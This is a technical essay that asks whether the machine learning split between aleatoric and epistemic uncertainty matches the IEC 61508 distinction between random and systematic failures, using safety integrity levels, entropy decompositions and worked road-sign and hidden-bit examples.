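# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty as a Way to Classify Random and Systematic Failures of Machine Learning

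## Two ways of sorting failures and uncertainty

Safety engineers divide the failures of a machine into random and systematic ones. Random failures happen because a part wears out or breaks, and systematic failures happen because somebody made a mistake, for instance in the specification or the code. Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The two distinctions developed in separate fields, but both become relevant when people's safety depends on a learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers then have to decide what kind of failure a missed pedestrian is and what to do about it. The question is whether they can settle both by classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

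### Random and systematic failure in IEC 61508

The standard definitions of the engineers' terms are in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard on functional safety. Functional safety, as IEC (2022) defines it, is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A typical safety function is a light barrier that stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. The definitions below come from the second edition, published in 2010. The third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is still in development, and voting on its first part has a closing date of 13 November 2026.

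*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, quotes both definitions with their notes. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from at least one degradation mechanism in the hardware. Parts vary in manufacture and degrade at different speeds, so equipment with many parts fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". For example, a manufacturer with ten thousand relays in service can predict roughly how many will stick this year, but not which ones will stick on a given day.

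A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some similar factor can remove that cause. Ordinary repair usually leaves the cause in place, and an engineer can induce the failure by simulating it. The standard's examples are all human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware, or in the design or implementation of the software. Any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic.

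"Random" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in statistics; Ladkin explains it as "that your kit breaks". Schäbe (2025) points out in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that systematic failures can also occur at random times. Suppose a controller cannot withstand a low temperature that its specification says it can. It will fail on the first night that is cold enough, and when that night comes depends on the weather. The failure is deterministic only in the sense that it has one definite cause.

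### Targets for one kind, methods for the other

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how dependable they have to be. Each level comes with a numerical limit on dangerous failures, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits from the standard:

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
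|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column to functions that work continuously or very often. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Concepts and Requirements* that critical railway signalling functions often have to meet SIL 4.

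For hardware, an engineer can check such a limit by arithmetic. Schäbe writes that most analysts assume a constant failure rate λ, which makes the chance that a part survives to time t equal to e^(−λt). The assumption holds reasonably well if burn-in tests weed out early failures and technicians replace parts before they age. For example, suppose a shutdown valve fails unnoticed once in a million hours on average, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve has failed when it is needed is about λ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0044, which is within the range for SIL 2.

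No such sum exists for systematic failures. According to the standard, the events leading to them "cannot easily be predicted", which rules out an accurate failure rate. For example, there are no usable statistics on how often a design team will forget a requirement. IEC 61508 instead has tables of development methods, and the SIL determines which of them a team should apply at each step. According to Schäbe, groups of experts compiled these methods from experience, under headings such as quality management, safe design, verification and testing. He adds that nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models, because nobody knows how. The standard's seventh part, IEC's *Overview of techniques and measures* (2010), also separates the two kinds of failure, with one annex on controlling random hardware failures and another on avoiding systematic ones.

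Software failures are all systematic, since code does not wear out. If a program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time. Statistics can still be useful for software because, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues, the inputs may well be random, and then the failures occur at random too. But IEC 61508 does not require a statistical calculation for software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) notes that the probabilistic targets apply only to random hardware faults, and that the safety standards define no metric for how well the prescribed software methods work.

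A neural network is software, so its errors are systematic and the standard sets no target for them, even though developers routinely measure its error rate. That rate is high for safety engineering. Adler and Klaes put misclassification on common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, whereas SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in ten thousand demands.

### Data noise and model ignorance

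*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a survey and the standard introduction to the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty. It covers supervised learning, in which a learner receives example inputs x paired with outputs y and has to find a model, from some family of candidates, that predicts y from x.

Even if the true probability p(y | x) of every output were known for every input, it would often be impossible to predict the output with certainty, because the same input can go with different outputs. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true probabilities. The candidate models may not include the right one, or there may be too little training data to identify the best of them. Uncertainty is usually classed as epistemic if additional information could in principle reduce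 it, and as aleatoric otherwise.

The survey compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give each answer an even chance in both cases. A dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head, but no reference work would help predict the coin toss.

A distant upright shape at dusk might cover only a dozen grey pixels in a camera image. Identical images can show either a pedestrian or a post, and because of this data noise, even a perfect model could only give the probability of each. A network may also be uncertain about a person in a wheelchair who is close to the camera in full daylight, if its training images contained no wheelchairs. The image contains enough information to identify the person, but the network hasn't been trained to use it. A few thousand labelled photographs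 of wheelchair users would probably remove this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the distant shape.

A different sensor might help with the grey pixels, though, because aleatoric uncertainty is defined relative to a given set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data that overlap on one feature but can be separated once a second is added. A thermal camera could separate the pedestrian from the post in the same way. Adding inputs reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

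### Splitting the entropy

A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The chance of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. To tell these cases apart, a learner has to keep track of several candidate models and what each predicts.

Bayesian learning assigns each candidate h a probability p(h | D) based on how well it fits the training data D and how plausible it was beforehand. These probabilities can't be computed exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners often use an ensemble instead. They train the same kind of network several times, for example from different random starting points, and compare the outputs. Ensemble disagreement is how much the networks' outputs differ on an input, and it is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

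The usual way to put numbers on the two parts starts from Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

With two possible outputs, the entropy is 0 bits if one of them is certain and 1 bit if they are equally likely. Averaging the predictions of all the models, each with its weight, gives the overall prediction p(y | x, D). Its entropy then splits into two terms:

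$$H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x, h)\big]\Big] \;+\; I(y;\, h \mid x, D)$$

The left side is the total predictive uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy given the model, which is the average of each model's uncertainty about the output. Researchers interpret this term as the aleatoric part because it is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The second term is the mutual information between the model and the output. It measures how much knowing the right model would reduce the uncertainty on average, and researchers interpret it as the epistemic part.

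Suppose that there are two models with equal weight and that the outputs are "pedestrian" and "post". In the first case both models say 50/50. The average prediction is 50/50 and the total is 1 bit. Each model on its own also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and nothing remains for the mutual information. Finding out which model is right would be no help, because they agree. In the second case one model says 100/0 and the other says 0/100. The average is 50/50 again, with a total of 1 bit, but each model is certain and has an entropy of 0. The whole bit is now mutual information. Most real cases lie in between:

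| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A system that used only the average prediction would treat the three rows alike. If it also separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, its designers could respond to the first row with a better sensor or a slower vehicle, and to the last by collecting and labelling more images of that kind.

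### Calibration, distribution shift and the safety case

Such numbers are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 percent of the images that it labels "pedestrian" with 80 percent confidence should show one. The survey shows EfficientNet, an image classifier, giving the wrong label "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14 percent confidence. This mistake alone doesn't prove bad calibration, because even a calibrated model would get about one in six such answers wrong. Showing that the model is overconfident would require a large set of answers at that confidence level, with clearly more than a sixth of them wrong.

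Observed frequencies also depend on where the data come from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, mention a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that performed poorly on images from other recording sites. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the basic difficulty with coin tossing. A long run of tosses gives a good estimate of a coin's bias and a fair idea of the estimate's accuracy, but both no longer apply if someone swaps the coin.

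An engineer would use any of these figures in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Adler and Klaes use the broader term "assurance case" and divide it into claims, the argument for them, the supporting evidence and explicit assumptions. One of their examples is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If the component relies on an infrared camera, the assurance case must include the assumption that the worker's body heat is detectable through their clothing, and the operator may have to restrict what workers wear to make that true.

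### The proposed correspondence

Data noise can be seen as the learned component's counterpart of random failure, and model ignorance as its counterpart of systematic failure. The terminology fits this mapping, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty and "systematic" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. The concepts are also similar. Nobody can foresee which blurred image the network will get wrong or which relay will stick, but both kinds of failure may happen at a steady rate. A gap in the training data, like a forgotten requirement, stays in the product until somebody changes the product.

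The translation has its critics, but engineers like it because it promises a measurable quantity for each category. They could use expected entropy like a failure rate, estimating it, comparing it with a target and reducing it with a second sensor. Mutual information would quantify the systematic side, for which IEC 61508 has only prescribed methods. A team could track mutual information as it fell with a growing training set, and release the network only once the value was low enough. The vehicle could keep computing it on the road and slow down whenever the ensemble disagreed about what was ahead.

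## Conceptual arguments on whether the two pairs match

The best argument that the two pairs match is that their remedies are similar. Engineers address both systematic failures and epistemic uncertainty by changing the product, which for a learned component usually means retraining it. Random failures from wear and aleatoric uncertainty from data noise remain however carefully the team works, so engineers count the resulting failures and add a second relay or sensor.

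Writers in other fields have drawn similar parallels. The standard guide to stating uncertainty in metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes Type A from Type B contributions. In *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024) read Type A as random deviations, which a laboratory evaluates from repeated measurements, and Type B as systematic influences of the equipment and surroundings. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue that learned models have both random and systematic errors. If they are right, safety standards need a category for random errors in this kind of software, and aleatoric uncertainty seems the obvious thing to put in it.

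In IEC 61508, "random" and "systematic" classify failures, which are events with causes, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" classify uncertainty. A model can be uncertain about an answer that turns out to be right, or certain about one that turns out to be wrong. To translate between the pairs, an engineer therefore has to work out which kind of uncertainty was behind each failure. Whether this gives the same classification as the IEC definitions depends a good deal on what "random" means.

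### Two senses of "random"

When a relay sticks because its contacts have worn, the failure is random in the IEC sense because the part itself has changed. A fault in a program does not change after release, and its failures are random only if the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably.

Random and systematic failures may produce similar logs of failure times, but they respond differently to repair and duplication. A technician can replace a stuck relay with a new one of the same type and expect it to work, whereas a new computer running the same program will fail on the same input. The difference under duplication matters even more for safety. If one shutdown valve is stuck with probability 0.0044, two valves that fail independently are both stuck with a probability of roughly 0.00002. If a neural network has an error rate of 0.4 percent, two copies given the same images will both be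 wrong on the same 0.4 percent of them.

### The earlier dispute about software

Safety engineers argued about this second sense of "random" long before they used neural networks. Passenger aircraft had to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, but the requirement excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers treat every other risk numerically. They accepted that software fails only through design faults. In their model, a program starts with a finite number of faults and encounters them "in a purely unpredictable fashion". Each fault causes failures at its own rate, which depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur.

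This model explains why later repairs in test data improve reliability less than earlier ones. Programmers find and remove faults with high failure rates early, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and removing each one helps less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 units after 130, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

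So systematic failures can have rates, and by 1993 there was a large literature on estimating them. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate applies only to a program in a particular environment, and users of the same program can see very different rates. Nobody at the time knew how to predict a program's reliability under one selection of inputs from tests with another, or even how to describe the "stress" that an environment puts on software. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program.

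Rushby's *What Is S/W Assurance?* gives the same reason for probabilistic software requirements: engineers cannot rule out failures with certainty because the environment is uncertain. Brookhaven National Laboratory adopted this view in its work on nuclear power plant software for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of the two methods in NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) estimates the number of defects from the quality of the development work, then derives the probability of failure on demand from those defects and the operating environment that can trigger them. The other method runs the software on test cases that represent the plant conditions in which it must act.

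Although there was agreement that a probability exists, the NRC wrote in the same report that there were no consensus methods for quantifying the reliability of digital systems. According to the NRC, a subcommittee that reviewed work on the first method doubted that experts could convert fault density into a failure rate without bias.

The words "aleatory" and "epistemic" also occur in this literature, but in a sense that doesn't fit the proposed correspondence. In *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing critical systems, the aleatory probability of a dangerous failure is the system's actual probability, which is generally unknown. The epistemic probability is what an assessor can justify from the evidence. If all of a system's dangerous failures come from software, they are all systematic under IEC 61508, yet their probability is still aleatory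 in the chapter's terms. The epistemic part is the assessor's ignorance of that probability, which can concern relays as well as code.

### When a failure rate carries over to new conditions

In a 2025 paper, Schäbe reaches a similar conclusion starting from hardware. He divides systematic failures into two cases. In the first, the system contains an error that has no effect until an outside influence activates it, like the flaw in the controller that fails on the first cold night.

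The second sub-case is a weak point that introduces an additional random failure mechanism. Schäbe's example is a mechanical part that the designer made too thin and that eventually breaks from fatigue. Fatigue is a degradation mechanism, so the break fits the definition of a random hardware failure. Only a new design will remove its cause, so it also fits the definition of a systematic failure. The distinction between random and systematic failures is evidently less clear than the standard suggests, even for a simple mechanical part.

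Both sub-cases may still allow a probability model. Schäbe is more interested in when engineers may take a failure rate from a laboratory or a handbook and use it somewhere else, and he gives two conditions:

- **Condition A:** probability must still apply at all. If a railway's traction voltage reaches electronics that cannot withstand it, the electronics fail at once, and the rate from the laboratory is irrelevant. He puts a hacker's attack in the same class.
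- **Condition B:** the probability distribution must be the same one. A mechanical part under a heavier load still has a distribution of lifetimes, but a different distribution from the one that the laboratory measured.

He sees measures against systematic failures partly as a way to protect these conditions, although this was not the main aim of the experts who compiled them. He finds no proof that the measures are sufficient, and no estimate in the standards of how far a remaining systematic fault could shift a calculated probability.

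His claim that nobody has ever modelled systematic failures probabilistically is too strong, at least if it includes software, because Littlewood and Strigini were comparing such models three decades earlier. The claim is more plausible for hardware, and he limits his paper to hardware. His two conditions are still useful for software because they distinguish an environment that changes a failure rate from one that makes the rate meaningless.

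### Four hundred wrong frames

In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains a network to classify road signs, fixes its weights and runs it on 100,000 camera frames from the roads where it will operate. The network misclassifies 400 of them. In 100 of these, glare has saturated the pixels that should show the sign. Another 250 show a sign variant that was absent from the training data. The other 50 are ordinary pictures of two signs so similar that the pictures lie close to the network's decision boundary.

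| | Glare (100 frames) | Unknown variant (250 frames) | Near the boundary (50 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same frame fail again? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does more data from the same source help? | No | No | Some |
| Does targeted data help? | No | Yes | Probably |
| Does a new sensor help? | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Error rate under stable conditions | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Uncertainty behind the failures | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Mixed |
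| Type of failure under IEC 61508 | Systematic | Systematic | Systematic |

All 400 frames fail again if the developer replays them, because the weights and the pixels are the same. Some failures in a real vehicle would not repeat this way. Delseny and colleagues mention the single event upset, in which a particle of radiation disturbs an electronic component, as an example of a random error. If that happened in the network's memory during one frame, the network would process the frame correctly on replay.

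These failures need different remedies. More photographs, even of glare, would not help with the saturated frames, because the pixels contain nothing to learn from. A camera with a wider brightness range might have kept the sign visible. For the unknown variant, another 100,000 training images from the old source would probably again contain no examples, but a few hundred pictures of the right sign could solve the problem. The boundary frames are harder to assign. Some may show signs so small and blurred that either answer fits the pixels. In others the network may have put the boundary between signs slightly in the wrong place, which more data would correct, but a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

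Every remedy in the table, including the new camera, is a change to the design. By the IEC definition, all 400 failures are therefore systematic, including the aleatoric ones. A supporter of the correspondence could reply that this definition is too narrow for learned components, and that "random" should mean any failure with a stable rate. But then all 400 failures are random, because each group has such a rate, so neither definition separates the aleatoric failures from the epistemic ones.

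The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful to the developer. Once engineers know the failures are systematic, they have to choose a design change, and the kind of uncertainty suggests whether to spend money on a different camera or on more training photographs. IEC 61508 doesn't make that distinction. Classifying the glare as a random hardware failure would instead suggest adding a second camera of the same type, but the sun would probably blind both.

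The error rate of 0.4 percent is also uncertain, and more so because frames from a moving car are not independent. If they were, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.36 to 0.44 percent. But the 250 pictures of the unknown variant might come from ten signs, each filmed in 25 consecutive frames. The next 100,000 frames could easily contain six or fourteen such signs, and so 150 or 350 of these failures.

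Then there is Schäbe's condition B. The overall rate p is a weighted sum over types of frame,

$$p = \sum_g w_g\, f_g ,$$

where w_g is the share of frames of type g and f_g is the fraction of them that the network gets wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 frames had glare and that the network failed on half. In winter the sun is lower, and 800 frames in 100,000 might have glare. At the same fraction of errors that makes 400 failures from glare alone, and the overall rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. Across a border where the unknown variant is the standard sign, it might appear in 5 percent of frames, and the rate would exceed 5 percent. The network is the same in all three places. For a breach of condition A, imagine a camera update that swaps the red and blue channels. Nearly every sign might then come out wrong from the first frame, and the old rate would say nothing about it.

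### Are learned models random by nature?

The two most direct statements on this question contradict each other. Delseny and colleagues write that all machine learning models are "stochastic by nature" and therefore affected by random errors. They observe that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, considers only systematic errors in software, and conclude that current software standards do not apply to learned software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that software failures are systematic, and that hardware techniques based on random failures suit learned models even less than they suit ordinary software.

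The white paper defines random error as the irreducible variation between repeated measurements of the same quantity. A systematic error gives the same wrong value every time. By this definition, a fixed network's errors on fixed images are systematic. But the camera and network together show random error, because two pictures of the same sign taken a moment apart differ slightly in their pixels, and the network may get one right and the other wrong.

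For the learned model itself, the paper translates the two kinds of error into variance and bias. Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance is error from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training data. These terms belong to a standard decomposition. For a model f̂ that predicts a number y from an input x, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}} ,$$

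where f(x) is the true average of y for that input, and the averages of f̂ run over all the training sets that the developer might have drawn.

Suppose that networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian from an image, and that across images that look like this one, the true distance averages 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Networks trained on different samples predict 21 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The expected squared error is 2.25 square metres, of which 0.25 comes from noise, 1 from bias and 1 from variance. Only the noise is aleatoric. The variance comes from the limited training set and shrinks as the set grows, so it is epistemic, like the bias. If variance is the random error of machine learning, as the white paper suggests, then random error is epistemic, and the proposed correspondence wrongly pairs it with aleatoric uncertainty.

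Variance also has little to do with failures in service, because it describes how the output would differ between training runs. A manufacturer may train many networks but installs only one. If that network happens to estimate 22 metres for this image, it will estimate 22 metres in every car of the fleet. The white paper's practical complaint is stronger. Learned components have measurable error rates that are often too high to ignore, and software standards have no place for such figures. That remains a problem even if every error is systematic.

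Khlaaf's classification follows the IEC and ISO definitions, and the frames support it. Her example of a systematic failure is a race condition, where two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Such a failure can look random to a user because it depends on tiny differences in timing, but only correcting the program will remove it. She also calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. This claim is hard to reconcile with the reliability models that Littlewood and Strigini describe, which they thought suitable for modest targets but not for targets near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

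Her stronger objection is that counting failures as if they were random does not help anyone find the design problems behind them. An engineer who knew only the 0.4 percent error rate would not know that more than half of the errors came from a single sign. Khlaaf recommends that developers start from the operational design domain, a description of the specific conditions in which the system should behave properly. A team that had listed the sign variants on its roads might have noticed the gap before measuring anything.

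### Statistical and systematic uncertainty in physics

Physicists also use the word "systematic", but not to mean "epistemic". In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn that the machine learning terms "do not clearly map" onto those of physics. A particle physics experiment usually keeps the same design and collects more data, which reduces its statistical uncertainty but not its systematic uncertainty. Many physicists therefore find it backwards when machine learning researchers use "statistical" for the irreducible, aleatoric part and "systematic" for the reducible, epistemic part.

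Duarte and colleagues see no paradox, because people who call epistemic uncertainty reducible are thinking of new kinds of data that improve the model, while physicists are thinking of more data of the old kind. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 5 grams too high, and its single readings also scatter with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The error of the average due to scatter falls with the square root of the number of readings, so after 100 weighings it is down to 0.2 grams. Single readings still scatter by 2 grams, and the offset is still 5 grams. More weighings would not change the offset, but one weighing of a reference mass would expose it. Similarly, more images from the old roads cannot correct the network's errors on the unknown sign, but images of the sign can.

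*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) treats the two pairs as separate axes. "Statistical" and "systematic" describe the source of an uncertainty, and "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe its nature. The paper gives examples for three of the four possible combinations. A parameter poorly determined from a small data set is statistical and epistemic, a theory with missing terms is systematic and epistemic, and intrinsic detector noise and quantum randomness are systematic and aleatoric. The shared vocabulary would lead one to expect uncertainties that are both statistical and aleatoric, but the paper leaves that combination empty because, by its definition, statistical uncertainty falls with more data and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

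Some physicists classify these errors differently. Duarte and colleagues say that most of the literature associates aleatoric uncertainty with the statistical uncertainty of repeating an experiment many times. The disagreement seems to be about whether "statistical" refers to the 2 grams of scatter or to the 0.2 grams of error in the average. Either way, the scale's offset stops being epistemic once somebody checks it, but it remains a systematic error until somebody corrects it.

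The parallel with metrology is also weaker than it looks. Schiering and colleagues describe systematic influences as Type B, but the method they describe represents both types as probability distributions and propagates them into the final result. A laboratory can therefore quantify a systematic influence, whereas IEC 61508 uses "systematic" for failures that engineers don't quantify. Using the metrological meaning to justify the correspondence would make the terms match but ignore the reason safety engineers separated the two kinds of failure.

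### The choice of model and what it leaves out

Aleatoric uncertainty depends on both the model and which inputs it receives. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores how the die leaves the hand but predictable, at least in principle, for one that follows every detail of its motion. They trace the general point to the engineering reliability literature, where Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen are its best-known advocates. The point has limits, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model would predict when a given atom will decay.

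The same reasoning applies to the relay. If a manufacturer knows only how many relays stick per year, the uncertainty about which day a particular relay will stick is aleatoric. If technicians measure the wear on its contacts every month, they may be able to predict the failure fairly well, because much of the uncertainty came from not knowing the relay's condition. IEC 61508 classifies the failure as a random hardware failure both before and after the measurements, because it still results from degradation. So the uncertainty about a random failure can be mostly epistemic, just as the uncertainty about the systematic glare failures was aleatoric.

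*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) starts from this dependence on models. Its example is an imaginary universe with two planets. A deterministic model based on Newton's laws predicts every future position from the planets' starting positions and velocities. An observer could instead record the planets' positions repeatedly and build a probabilistic model of how likely each planet is to be in a given region. Both models describe the planets correctly, so whether a planet's position is certain or random depends partly on the chosen model.

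In the probabilistic model, the uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatoric. The observer estimates the probabilities from a limited number of observations, and the gap between these estimates and the true probabilities is epistemic uncertainty, which narrows with more observations. Then a third planet makes the other two move in a way that contradicts both models. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, which means complete ignorance in the model of some relevant aspect of the system. They admit that the border between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that epistemic uncertainty is about how accurate a model is and ontological uncertainty is about whether it is correct. They also suggest using the observer's surprise as a guide to which kind was present.

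The uncertainty about the unknown road sign was epistemic if the developers had listed the variant but not yet photographed it, and could therefore have planned for it, or ontological if nobody on the team knew that the sign existed. This distinction matters for using measured epistemic uncertainty to gauge systematic failure. Suppose that every network in an ensemble assigns a probability of 99 percent to the variant being a familiar speed limit sign. The total entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero. The ensemble therefore shows no epistemic uncertainty about a sign that none of its members has learned, and neither value would prompt the vehicle to slow down.

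This is why Gansch and Adee recommend different measures for different classes. Components that report their own epistemic uncertainty, or sensors with overlapping fields of view, can help a vehicle tolerate some gaps in its designers' knowledge. These measures do little against ontological uncertainty, because designers can only build in protection against things they know about. Restricting the conditions of use helps prevent unforeseen situations, and observing vehicles after release helps find those that still occur. For systems on open roads, Gansch and Adee think that a manufacturer can never dismiss ontological uncertainty completely, and that the safety case should show how the manufacturer has dealt with it.

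## Mathematical results on splitting uncertainty in two

An engineer who accepts that all of a network's errors are systematic may still want to use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to decide what to do next. If most of the uncertainty is epistemic, the engineer would collect more data and retrain the network to reduce it. This only works if more data removes epistemic uncertainty, and machine learning researchers often define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In a widely cited 2017 paper, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal describe it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data".

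*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, preprint, June 2026) argues that this definition contradicts the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the model and the output. The proof uses an example small enough to check by hand.

### A hidden bit outside the training data

Each input in the example has a single feature X, which is 0 or 1. X = 0 could represent driving at home, and X = 1 driving in a neighbouring country where level crossings have a lamp not found at home. A hidden bit J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines whether the lamp means "go" or "stop". The correct label at X = 1 is always J, while the labels at X = 0 are fair coin flips independent of J. All the training data come from X = 0, but the model must predict a label at X = 1.

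1. With no data, the label at X = 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is log 2, which is 1 bit or, in the natural-logarithm units that Young uses, 0.693 nats.
2. Anyone who knew J would know the label. The expected entropy given J is therefore zero, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric and the mutual information is the full log 2.
3. Labels at X = 0 are coin flips whatever J is, so they leave the two values of J equally likely. The mutual information is still log 2 after a thousand training examples, or after a billion.
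4. A single label at X = 1 reveals J, and the mutual information falls to zero.

The usual measure classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic. No amount of further training data reduces it, though, so none of it is epistemic under the usual definition. It would then have to be aleatoric, but the measure's aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

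The way out is to say which data one has in mind. Young divides uncertainty into three parts, with reducibility depending on how the new data are collected. The last column of the table applies to a noisier version of the example, in which the label at X = 1 matches J only nine times in ten:

| Part | What removes it | Amount at X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if J is known | 0.33 nats |
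| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | 0 |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | 0.37 nats |

An engineer who takes a high epistemic value as a reason to collect more data could spend the whole budget collecting it on roads at home. The unknown road sign in the previous section posed the same problem.

### A condition met once in ten million samples

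Real training data are rarely so cleanly separated from the conditions of use. A few drivers will have crossed the border with a camera running. Young therefore lets a small fraction η of the training samples come from X = 1. With any positive fraction, the mutual information eventually goes to zero, so the strict contradiction disappears. But the data may run out long before that. If ε is the label noise at X = 1 and h(ε) its entropy, the mutual information after n samples satisfies

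$$\mathrm{EU}(n) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\big(\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)\big) \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac12 .$$

Suppose the label noise is 0.1, the training set has one million samples and the condition occurs once in ten million. Then nη is 0.1, and multiplying it by 0.8² gives 0.064, well under one half. With no data, the mutual information is log 2 − h(0.1), or about 0.37 nats. By the bound, at least a quarter of this, about 0.09 nats, remains after a million samples.

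The true figure is much higher than the bound. A million samples have about a 90 percent chance of containing no instance of the condition, in which case the full 0.37 nats remain. On average, therefore, at least 0.33 nats remain, so the samples remove little of the uncertainty.

Young's other bounds show how much the source of the data matters. After k observations made under the condition itself, the mutual information is at most 0.6^k nats for this noise level, so ten such observations reduce it to about 0.006 nats or less. Getting ten from ordinary driving would take about a hundred million samples.

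These figures are for a worst case in which data from ordinary conditions carry no information about the rare one. A real network might generalise from the lamps it has seen at home, in which case ordinary data would help somewhat. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the lamp exists and is only unsure what it means. A team that had never heard of the lamp would have no J in its model to calculate with, and its uncertainty would be ontological in Gansch and Adee's sense.

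### When new data raise the measure

Mutual information can even rise as data come in. Suppose that J and the label to be predicted are two independent coin flips, and that a sensor reports only whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict the label, so the mutual information is zero. After the reading, J determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. The total uncertainty about the label has not changed, but all of it now counts as epistemic instead of aleatoric.

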